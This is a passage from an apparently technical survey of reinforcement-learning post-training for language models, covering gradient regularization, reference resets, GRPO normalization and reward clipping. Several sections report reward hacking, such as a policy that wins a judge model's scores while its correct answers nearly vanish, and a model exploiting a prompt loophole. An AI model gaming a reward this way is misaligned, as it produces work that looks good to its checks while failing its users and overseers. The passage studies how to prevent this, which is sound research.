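Suppose a full stop is really worth 0.1 points. Under the "sharp" reward it is worth 1.9. The two Canberra answers make up 24% of sampled pairs, and the formula gives an excess loss of at least 0.057 nats from this pair alone. The actual excess loss is 0.084 nats.

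Several of these assumptions don't hold for language models. They sample discrete tokens, so they have no mean response with Gaussian noise around it. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the distance between hidden states, which could be small for texts with similar meanings.

The first proof also has weaknesses in its own setting. For a single prompt, the slope of the average reward is already zero at an exact maximum, however narrow the peak. The limit on sharp pairs at that maximum depends only on M and the noise, so a flatter maximum doesn't improve it. The proposition also gives an upper limit on the range of response changes that a flat maximum covers, but a guarantee needs a lower limit. The second proof doesn't need a Gaussian policy, but it shows only that sharp pairs imply a less accurate proxy, and a perfectly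 smooth proxy can still be wrong.

### Measuring sharpness

Ackermann and colleagues measure sharpness in a real model by adding 32 random perturbations to the policy's weights, one at a time, and recording the largest drop in expected proxy reward. With a billion weights, a random perturbation almost never points in the steepest direction, so this method underestimates the worst-case drop. The measurement also depends on the reward scale, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the measured sharpness by 10.

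In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaced the reference policy. After each replacement, the size of the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient, the sharpness, and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses all shrank.

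This pattern fits the theory but has other possible explanations. The gradient also shrinks when reward variance falls, whether or not the rewards are right. The experiment measured the total loss, not the excess loss, so the loss could have fallen because the policy's responses became easier to rank.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization adds a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient:

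maximize E[r] − γ · ‖∇E[r]‖²

Differentiating this penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with finite differences. They treat the negative reward as a loss and compute its gradient, g₁. They then move the weights by ε · g₁, which slightly lowers the reward, and compute a second gradient, g₂, from the same responses. Finally, they restore the original weights and pass the optimizer the combined gradient

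g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε

The difference between g₂ and g₁ is large where the reward surface curves sharply. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the combined gradient was g₂, apart from limits on gradient size. Using g₂ in this way is nearly the same as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older method that also uses the gradient at a slightly worse point nearby but fixes the length of the perturbation.

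The right γ depends on the reward scale. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the first term of the objective by 10 and the penalty by 100, so γ must be divided by 10 to keep the balance. Regularization adds little computation. In one setup, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step.

The first comparison used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and also judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent for Qwen 2.5 models.

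| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process, including training new reward models, twice more for the middle size. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did better than both, winning 42.4% of comparisons, while gradient regularization won 40.2%.

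The second comparison used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward for correctness came either from a rule or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model, which received the right answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
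| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the larger model learned to get high scores from the judge but almost stopped giving correct answers. Gradient regularization prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 points. The figures for the larger model appear to come from single runs. The KL penalty may also be a weak baseline, because the team didn't tune β for these problems and put the penalty in the loss, whereas Shah and colleagues got higher accuracy by subtracting the log-ratio from the reward.

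Gradient regularization also helped when a rule checked the answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it raised the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with regularization but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it. Ackermann and colleagues call the unregularized model's focus on easy problems a form of reward hacking. But the rule scored these answers correctly, so gradient regularization may improve training for reasons unrelated to proxy errors.

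### Why a reference reset is not a smaller β

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on unusually long training runs, describes reference resets as a fix for slow progress. As the policy drifted, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The training code therefore replaced the reference periodically with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages.

On TL;DR, Ackermann and colleagues found large gains from resets for three of four models. The gold reward model scored the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's summaries above the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. The rate rose from 68.5% to 76.4% for a larger Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a small Qwen model, but fell slightly from 82.5% to 82.0% for a larger Qwen model.

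In theory, resets should do the same as weakening the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the exponential tilts multiply, and after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one run at β = 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these settings, the proxy rewards were similar at step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β they tried did as well as the resets. Lowering β over time to match the optimum in every round came closer but still did worse.

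The two approaches must therefore reach different policies with similar proxy rewards. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. The stronger penalty holds the policy near the region the previous round found, and continuing to train after the reward levels off moves it toward a flatter part of that region. Longer rounds did improve the trade-off between KL and gold reward. However, gradient regularization reached only 58.4% at best on the same task with the same Pythia model. If this score measures the same win rate, resets must do more than reduce the gradient.

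The equivalence assumes the standard KL, so the form of the penalty may also contribute. With k3 in the loss, as is common in GRPO, the tilts don't combine in the same way. For a single choice that starts with a 50% success rate and earns 1 point per success, five rounds at β = 1 raise the success rate to 97.9%, while one run at β = 0.2 raises it to 91.0%.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation called coverage collapse, in which a policy gradient can make the best responses rarer even as the average reward rises. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In a tabular policy, each logit changes in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. The second response's logit therefore rises 3.6 times as fast as the best response's, and the first update makes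 the best response less likely. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six, but training makes it so rare that recovery takes exponentially many steps.

In that case, a KL penalty toward the starting policy doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to prevent the collapse. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, and the small improvements from each round add up. This could explain why resets reach a high reward faster, but not why they reach a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward, because in the theory, the training reward is the true reward.

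Resetting the reference also removes the limit on total drift. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that repeatedly updating the reference concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs unless another term ties the policy to the original model. This concentration encourages reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect.

### Flatness in robots and images

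The link between flat rewards and robust behavior comes from robotics. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if small changes to a policy's weights don't affect its reward, small changes to its actions won't either. They define a flat maximum as one where the reward stays exactly constant under small weight changes. Ackermann and colleagues relax this definition to allow a small drop. In Lee and Yoon's navigation task, which had a narrow gap between obstacles, the policy trained with ordinary PPO took the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while the policy trained with PPO and SAM kept a safer distance.

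Lee and Yoon also trained simulated robots. When they added noise to a running robot's actions, its average reward fell from 4,758 to 1,469 with PPO and from 6,523 to 4,949 with SAM. SAM's reward surface was much flatter, with a maximum curvature of 276 compared with 15,193 for PPO. SAM also reduced the harm from random noise added to the reward during training. But these results are weak evidence about reward hacking, because random noise averages out over many samples and a proxy's constant errors don't.

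Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested whether sharpness is connected to reward hacking in image generation. They measured sharpness as how much a small change to an image could lower its reward. As they fine-tuned an image generator, sharpness correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from two other preference models. Anything else that changed steadily during training could produce similar correlations.

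Training on the reward at the worst nearby image and the worst nearby weights then raised the scores from all three preference models, including the one used for training. The gains were largest with a method called AlignProp, where the training reward rose from 24.9 to 32.0 on one benchmark and the score from ImageReward, one of the other models, rose from 0.03 to 0.53. A small study with 17 human evaluators supported the result. Text models may not benefit as much, because these image methods follow the reward model's gradient with respect to the image, which leads directly to tiny changes that raise the score without improving the image. A language model trained with policy gradients learns only from the scores of the texts it samples.

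*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) did apply SAM to language models, though to preserve variety among correct answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, the average increase in loss under random weight noise fell from 0.443 to 0.060. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. On programming problems, the share solved at least once rose by 4.0 points and single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

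### The direction of parameter drift

Two training runs can move the weights equally far but in different directions. In a preliminary study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use singular value decomposition to find the main direction in which each weight matrix has changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. In a clean run, the main directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run that exploited the loophole, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1. The change of direction could be a result of learning the exploit rather than a cause of it.

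Their remedy starts with a short phase of supervised training on clean examples. During RL, they keep only the part of each gradient along the main directions from that phase. The table compares this projection with gradient regularization and SAM, using the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
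| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularization and SAM delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Projection did much better, but it relies on clean examples that the other methods didn't use. Stopping ordinary RL at its peak would also have kept most of the benefit.

### Broad hacks and exact answers

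The loophole result suggests that some hacks occupy broad peaks. A shortcut that works on many problems and in many wordings can survive small changes to both the responses and the weights. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that hacking is generally more brittle than honest problem-solving, since the reward function doesn't distinguish between them. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization could cause reward hacking where flat but wrong maxima exist, though they saw none in their experiments.

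A hack that starts out sharp can look flat once the policy uses it every time. If an exploit earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the reward variance disappears as the policy converges on the exploit, and so does the gradient. In Ackermann and colleagues' run with the judge model, the gradient grew as the hacking began. A growing gradient may therefore be a useful warning, but a small one doesn't show that the policy is behaving well.

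For the same reason, a policy can be flat on problems with only one acceptable answer. If 42 is right and 43 is wrong, the true reward is as sharp as possible, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. But a policy that answers 42 with 99.9% probability will still do so after a small change in its weights.

It is less clear why gradient regularization helps on problems the policy usually gets wrong. In the earlier model of a policy with a single weight, the penalty weakens the push toward the correct answer when the success rate is below 50% and strengthens it above 50%. The penalty should therefore favor easy problems, but Ackermann and colleagues found that it helped with hard ones on MATH.

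## Whitening and standard-deviation normalization

The right KL penalty coefficient depends on the reward scale, so most training code rescales the rewards or advantages, usually by dividing them by a standard deviation. The effect depends on which responses the standard deviation is computed over and on whether the code also divides the KL penalty by it.

Suppose the code divides the reward by s and leaves the penalty alone. Each response then earns r/s − β log(π/π_ref), which has the same optimum as

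r − (β · s) · log(π/π_ref)

When the code divides only the reward by its standard deviation s, the effective β in the reward's original units is β · s. If it also divides the penalty by s, s cancels and the effective β is still β.

### A fixed rescaling before training

OpenAI's code for Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments rescaled the reward model's output once, before RL began. As Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents, the code samples responses from the reference model, scores them, and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then uses

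r′ = (r − μ)/σ

It does this both before and after training the reward model, and μ and σ stay fixed during RL.

Normalizing the reward affects the optimum only by multiplying the effective β by σ. This makes β comparable between reward models with different units. The code started with β = 0.15 for two of its tasks. If the rescaled rewards were normally distributed and all their variance lay within prompts, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference would be 1/(2 · 0.15²), or about 22 nats. The controller's target was 6 nats, which would require a β of about 0.29 under the same assumptions.

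Some of the reward variance lies between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. The baseline removes those differences, so only the variance within prompts moves the policy. Two reward models with the same overall variance can therefore move the policy by different amounts, as the reward models of Razin and colleagues did.

### Division by a running standard deviation

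A fixed σ becomes outdated if the spread of the rewards changes during training. The code can instead keep a running estimate:

s_t² = ρ · s_{t−1}² + (1 − ρ) · v_t

Here v_t is the variance of the rewards in batch t, and ρ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99. Dividing by s_t keeps the rewards on a roughly constant scale, but if the penalty isn't also divided by s_t, the effective β changes with s_t. For a 0-or-1 reward, the standard deviation is 0.5 when every prompt has a 50% success rate and 0.22 when every prompt has a 95% success rate. The effective β therefore falls by more than half as the policy improves from 50% to 95%, although the configured β stays the same.

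The running average also reacts slowly to changes. If the standard deviation of the rewards jumps from 1 to 10, perhaps because the policy has found an exploit, the first estimate after the jump is only 1.4 with ρ = 0.99. The rescaled rewards in that batch then have a standard deviation of about 7, so the new high-scoring responses get unusually large advantages.

### Whitening over a batch

Whitening uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. In every minibatch, OpenAI's code whitened the rewards and then the advantages. Each token's reward is a penalty term, −β times its log-ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Hugging Face gives an example with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 and a score of 0.4, though its printed formula omits the minus sign. At β = 0.15, the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. Because the rewards already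 include the penalty, whitening divides the score and the penalty by the same number and keeps their relative sizes the same.

*Llama 2* describes the opposite order, in which Meta whitened the reward model's scores before subtracting the KL penalty. Because the penalty was applied to standardized scores, the same β would constrain the policy more in one pipeline than in the other unless the scores already had a standard deviation of 1.

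OpenAI's code whitened rewards by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and then adding the mean back, so scores from 1.2 to 2.0 with a mean of 1.6 would become 0.05 to 3.15. It did not add the mean back for advantages. Subtracting the mean from per-token rewards penalizes longer responses. If responses average 24 tokens and their scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, the mean reward per token is about 0.042, so subtracting it lowers a response's total reward by 0.42 points for every ten extra tokens. Adding the mean back after the division reduces this penalty to 0.30 points. The penalty made no difference in OpenAI's experiments, where all responses had the same length, but it could matter where lengths vary.

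Whitening the advantages gives them a standard deviation of 1 in every batch, so the updates don't shrink when the differences between responses do. Adam already compensates for most of this change in scale, except where the small constant in its denominator matters. Early in training, this constant is effectively much smaller in PyTorch's version of Adam than in the one OpenAI had used, and Hugging Face found that PyTorch's version produced about six times as much KL in the first two epochs. Larger rewards should have a similar effect, since they make the constant smaller relative to the gradients.

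Whitening also lets a few failures dominate the update when nearly all responses in a batch are correct. If 99% are correct, each failure gets −9.95 and each success gets +0.10. Because whitening subtracts the batch mean instead of each prompt's own mean, a response gets +0.10 even when every response to its prompt succeeded. Rewarding all of a prompt's responses equally has no effect on average, but it adds noise.

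### Division within each prompt's group

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Without the division, these would be +0.875 and −0.125.

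Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact formula for the resulting update. If k of n responses are correct, the group's standard deviation is σ = √(k(n − k))/n. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − k/n)/σ and each incorrect one gets −(k/n)/σ. Averaging the advantages times the gradients gives

update = σ · (mean ∇ log π of correct responses − mean ∇ log π of incorrect ones)

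Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. An evenly split group has a factor of 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a group with one success in eight has 0.33 with it and 0.11 without it. The division therefore reduces the ratio between the two groups' factors from 2.3 to 1.5. GRPO still updates most strongly on problems of medium difficulty if the difference between the two mean gradients is similar across problems.

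Subtracting the group mean does not change the objective. Bay and Yearick show that it gives the same advantages as a baseline computed from the other responses in the group, apart from a constant factor of (n − 1)/n.

### The drift of a standardized reward

Dividing a 0-or-1 reward by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), raises the margin between a correct and an incorrect response from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The reward variance becomes 1 at every success rate p, so the leading term of the optimal policy's KL changes from p(1 − p)/(2β²) to

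KL ≈ 1/(2β²)

Liu and colleagues conclude from this result in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* that, to leading order, dividing by the standard deviation gives every problem the same potential for learning. The table gives exact values for β = 5, where the formula predicts 0.020 nats for a standardized reward.

| Success rate | Standardized margin | KL, raw reward | KL, standardized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
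| 5% | 4.59 | 0.0011 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.0050 | 0.020 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |

The remaining differences come from skew, which dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove. At smaller values of β, the KL levels off near −ln p, and it again differs widely across the three problems.

The formula also assumes a fixed standard deviation, whereas GRPO recalculates it as the policy changes. With a separate KL penalty, the effective β for a prompt with success rate p is about β√(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p approaches 100%. Suppose the starting success rate is 50%, β = 1, and the penalty has the correct gradient. The optimal success rate is 73.1% with the raw reward and 88.1% with the reward divided by the reference policy's standard deviation. With GRPO's recalculated value and very large groups, the reward gradient exceeds the penalty gradient at every success rate, so training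 continues toward 100%. With groups of eight, the success rate settles at 91.4%, because groups with no failures become common and add nothing to the reward gradient.

At the small β typical of RLVR, all these optima are close to 100%, so dividing by the standard deviation mainly affects how the updates are distributed among problems.

### Difficulty bias

Bay and Yearick recount the argument behind Dr. GRPO, that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a difficulty bias by giving too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. Dr. GRPO therefore omits this division, along with a separate normalization by response length. With large groups, GRPO weights an increase in a problem's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Without the division, the weight is 1 at every success rate.

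The weight is the slope of 2 · arcsin(√p), so GRPO with large groups in effect maximizes the average of this function instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Going from 5% to 10% on one problem adds 0.19 to the function, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10, even though both gains raise the average success rate equally. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every problem, so the choice between them matters most when training stops early or the policy can't learn every problem.

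The extra weight can speed up learning on hard problems. In the earlier model of a policy with a single parameter, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes 1,013 units of time with the raw reward. Dividing by the exact standard deviation cuts this to 63. When the success rate starts at 1%, the time falls from 108 to 20.

Small groups get little of this benefit. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct response. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then makes the average update about 3 times as large, compared with 32 times for the exact standard deviation. At a 50% success rate, the division already doubles the update, which a higher learning rate could also do.

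Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

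The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own single-weight policy. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation and 88% without it. Part of this gap could reflect faster training overall, since omitting the division makes every update at least 50% smaller unless the learning rate is raised to compensate. Unlike in a language model, updates on one problem had no effect on the others.

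### The argument from curvature

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way of choosing step sizes. They study a simplified policy whose logits are linear in its weights, with one correct answer per problem. There, the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to its reward variance. Where the variance is low, the reward surface curves little, so the larger step produced by the division is safe.

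Their upper bound on GRPO's convergence time is lower than the one for unnormalized training if the average standard deviation of rewards within prompts stays below 0.4. This doesn't prove that GRPO is faster, and the result assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. In their experiments, gradients from different prompts were nearly unrelated at the start but became more alike during training. Their proxy for curvature rose with reward variance, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

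They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with three versions of the advantage, all of which subtracted the group mean. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Standard deviation used | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| The whole minibatch's | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

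All versions used the learning rate that worked best without normalization, so the comparison does not favor normalization. Accuracy on the hard problems had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points across runs, so the 1.8-point lead over minibatch normalization is uncertain. The three versions performed alike for the first 100 iterations, when the problems that produced any gradient had similar success rates. The lead over unnormalized training then grew to about 7 points on the hard problems before narrowing to 2.9.

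With a 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit disappeared in the main comparison. Accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% when dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the minibatch's, and 86.1% with no division. The model had solved 68% of these problems before training, so few still produced a gradient, and those had similar success rates. Ge and colleagues also note that in groups of eight, the factor 1/σ ranges only from 2 to 3, so the division can change the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.5. In a single run on harder problems, training with per-prompt normalization scored about 6 points higher on a test of competition mathematics than training without normalization.

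Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that samples prompts in proportion to their reward standard deviations and then divides each prompt's update by the same quantity. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the same direction as the unnormalized gradient. In theory, this removes the difficulty bias while keeping the adjusted step sizes. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% in the main comparison, but this may also be because it avoids problems with no reward variance.

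Other comparisons are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, training an 8-billion-parameter model without the standard-deviation division lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on chemistry, biology and tool use but raised it by 4 points on physics and materials science. Average accuracy was 65.8% with the division and 64.6% without it, and some test sets had fewer than 100 questions. In the unfiltered runs in Wang and colleagues' *RAGEN-2*, GRPO and Dr. GRPO were about equal on three tasks, but GRPO did far better on FrozenLake. Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently, which could have contributed to that gap.

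Liu and colleagues also tested the weighting in a different method, in which the model acts as its own teacher after seeing feedback. Weighting each question by √(p(1 − p)), as GRPO effectively does, gave an average accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 71.3% for p(1 − p) and 71.6% for equal weights. This is only indirect support for the milder preference for medium difficulty, because the method doesn't use GRPO's advantages.

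### Near ties and noise

Suppose a judge model gives four of eight responses to a prompt a score of 0.500 and the other four 0.501. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so GRPO turns the scores into advantages of −1 and +1. A group split evenly between complete failures and perfect answers would get the same advantages.

*RAGEN-2* includes a proposition that GRPO's normalization amplifies noise when reward variance is low. A simple model shows why. Let a score be the sum of real quality and an unrelated error, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e within the group. After the division, the error's standard deviation is

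σ_e/√(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If σ_e is 0.01 and σ_q is 0.1, the result is 0.10. If the policy's responses become more alike and σ_q falls to 0.001, the result rises to 0.995, so nearly all of the advantage is error. Without the division, the error's contribution would stay at 0.01 while the real signal shrank, and the update would shrink too.

This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' defense, which assumes exact gradients and correct 0-or-1 rewards. When a reliable checker finds a rare success, low variance means the problem is hard and enlarging the update can help, whereas low variance in a judge's nearly identical scores often means there is little to learn. The amplification is also limited for 0-or-1 rewards. In a group of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges an advantage by a factor of 3 at most, compared with 2,000 in the example of near-tied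 scores.

### Group or batch

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared normalization methods by training models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. When correct answers earned 1 and incorrect ones 0, normalizing within each prompt's group of responses gave more stable training and higher accuracy than normalizing over the whole batch, which often led to collapse when the batch's rewards were imbalanced. Normalizing over the batch worked well when the rewards were changed to 1 and −1. The paper concludes that normalization is sensitive to the reward scale.

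The formulas in the paper don't support that explanation. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles both the standard deviation and every difference from the mean, so the normalized advantages stay the same. The difference must come from something else, such as another term in the reward that didn't change in proportion, or random variation between runs. The paper reports these results only as curves, so it's hard to tell how large the effect was.

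A second experiment removed the division by the standard deviation from batch normalization. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on easy problems, where the rewards soon became almost uniform, but made little difference on hard problems, where the rewards remained varied. The result fits the concern about dividing by very small numbers, although Adam should offset a gradual decline in the standard deviation.

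Liu and colleagues then subtracted the group mean in every run and varied only the standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's, the opposite of what Ge and colleagues found for their smaller model. The batch's standard deviation is usually larger because it includes differences between prompts. Dividing by it also scales all advantages in a batch by the same factor, which Adam mostly absorbs, so this method is close to Dr. GRPO's treatment of rewards. No version of the division has proved consistently better, and the two studies used different models, learning rates and problems, so it is unclear which of these differences caused the disagreement.

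### Several rewards

Combining rewards before normalizing them can change their relative importance from one prompt to the next. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a long response loses 0.1. In a group where half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the length penalty changes a response's advantage by about 0.2. If all the answers are correct and half are long, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the same penalty changes the advantage by 2. The penalty's effect therefore grows tenfold as the policy masters the problem, and the developer's chosen weight no longer determines the balance between correctness and length.

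Constrained GRPO (Girgis et al., 2026) standardizes reward and cost advantages separately. Ge and colleagues explain that this prevents normalization from distorting the intended trade-off. In the example, the length penalty would make a difference of 2 in both groups before weighting. The developer then has to choose weights for the standardized rewards, because a weight chosen for the raw penalty would make it count ten times as much relative to correctness as intended. Separate normalization still enlarges small differences in each reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of near ties.

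### Scale problems and ranking errors

The four operations address different problems of scale. The last column describes the effective β when the KL penalty is outside the division.

| Operation | Problem it addresses | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rescaling | Reward models with different units | Constant |
| Running standard deviation | A spread that changes during training | Changes gradually |
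| Batch whitening | Updates that vary in size between batches | Changes with each batch |
| Division within groups | Differences in spread between prompts | Differs by prompt and changes with the policy |

None of these operations corrects a wrong ranking. Apart from the effect on length described above, each one multiplies all scores for a prompt by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which preserves the order of the responses. In the earlier example, the three responses had proxy rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, although the third was the worst. If a group contains one of each, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.23, −1.32 and +1.09, so it reinforces the worst response most. Yang and colleagues trained their policies on rewards standardized by GRPO, and overoptimization still occurred.

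## Clipping and bounding the reward

Clipping and sigmoid transforms shrink some reward margins more than others, unlike whitening and standard-deviation normalization. As a result, an extremely high score can receive hardly more reward than a good one. None of these four methods reverses the order of two responses, although clipping can make their rewards equal.

### How each transform treats a margin

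The table shows how much reward a response gains when its score r rises by one point at low, medium and high scores. The function clip(r, a, b) leaves scores between a and b unchanged and moves any other score to the nearer limit. Here, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt (here 0), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The min-max row assumes that scores so far have ranged from −10 to 10.

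| Transform | Formula | −6 to −5 | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed clipping | clip(r, −4, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, 5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running clipping, early | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) with μ = 0, s = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running clipping, later | the same with μ = 5, s = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
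| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 0.996 | 0.186 | 0.004 |
| Centered sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.004 | 0.150 | 0.004 |

A clipped reward has a slope of 1 inside its limits and 0 outside them. Min-max rescaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but its slope is the same everywhere, so it preserves the relative sizes of the margins. The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is close to 1 far below the reference score, 0.5 at the reference score and close to 0 far above it. The centered sigmoid is steepest at the reference score, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens on both sides.

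The exponential tilt magnifies these differences. At β = 0.05, raising a score from 5 to 6 makes a response 485 million times as likely relative to the others if the reward is unshaped, but only 1.09 times as likely under either sigmoid transform. Raising it from 1 to 2 still makes the response 42 times as likely under the log-sigmoid and 20 times as likely under the centered sigmoid. Part of the reduction comes from scale, because the centered sigmoid shrinks every margin at least fourfold. A comparison with the raw reward at the same β therefore reflects both the change of shape and a stronger effective penalty.

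### What a limit on the reward guarantees

If every reward lies between 0 and B, the optimal policy's KL from the reference policy is at most B/β. This KL equals E*[r]/β − log Z, where the average reward E*[r] can't exceed B and log Z can't be negative. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form. For rewards between 0 and 1, B/β is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 200 nats at β = 0.005, so the bound rules out very little when the penalty is weak.

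A ceiling can do more than this if it is set at the score where the proxy stops being reliable. The three responses in the earlier example have proxy rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy produces the worst response 86% of the time, and average quality is 0.47. A ceiling of 0.54 makes the worst response tie with the best one. The optimal policy then almost never produces the second response and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so the worst one appears 3.9% of the time. Average quality rises to 0.88, above the peak of about 0.82 without a ceiling.

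However, the same ceiling would do harm if the third response deserved its score, because training would no longer favor it over the others. Any limit low enough to block undeserved high scores also hides real differences in quality among very good responses.

Wang and colleagues argue that a cap alone isn't enough, because the penalty also preserves the starting model's biases. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user values the neutral answer at 2 and the slanted one at 1. At β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%. Rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%. With only two responses, tripling the gap between their rewards has the same effect as dividing β by 3.

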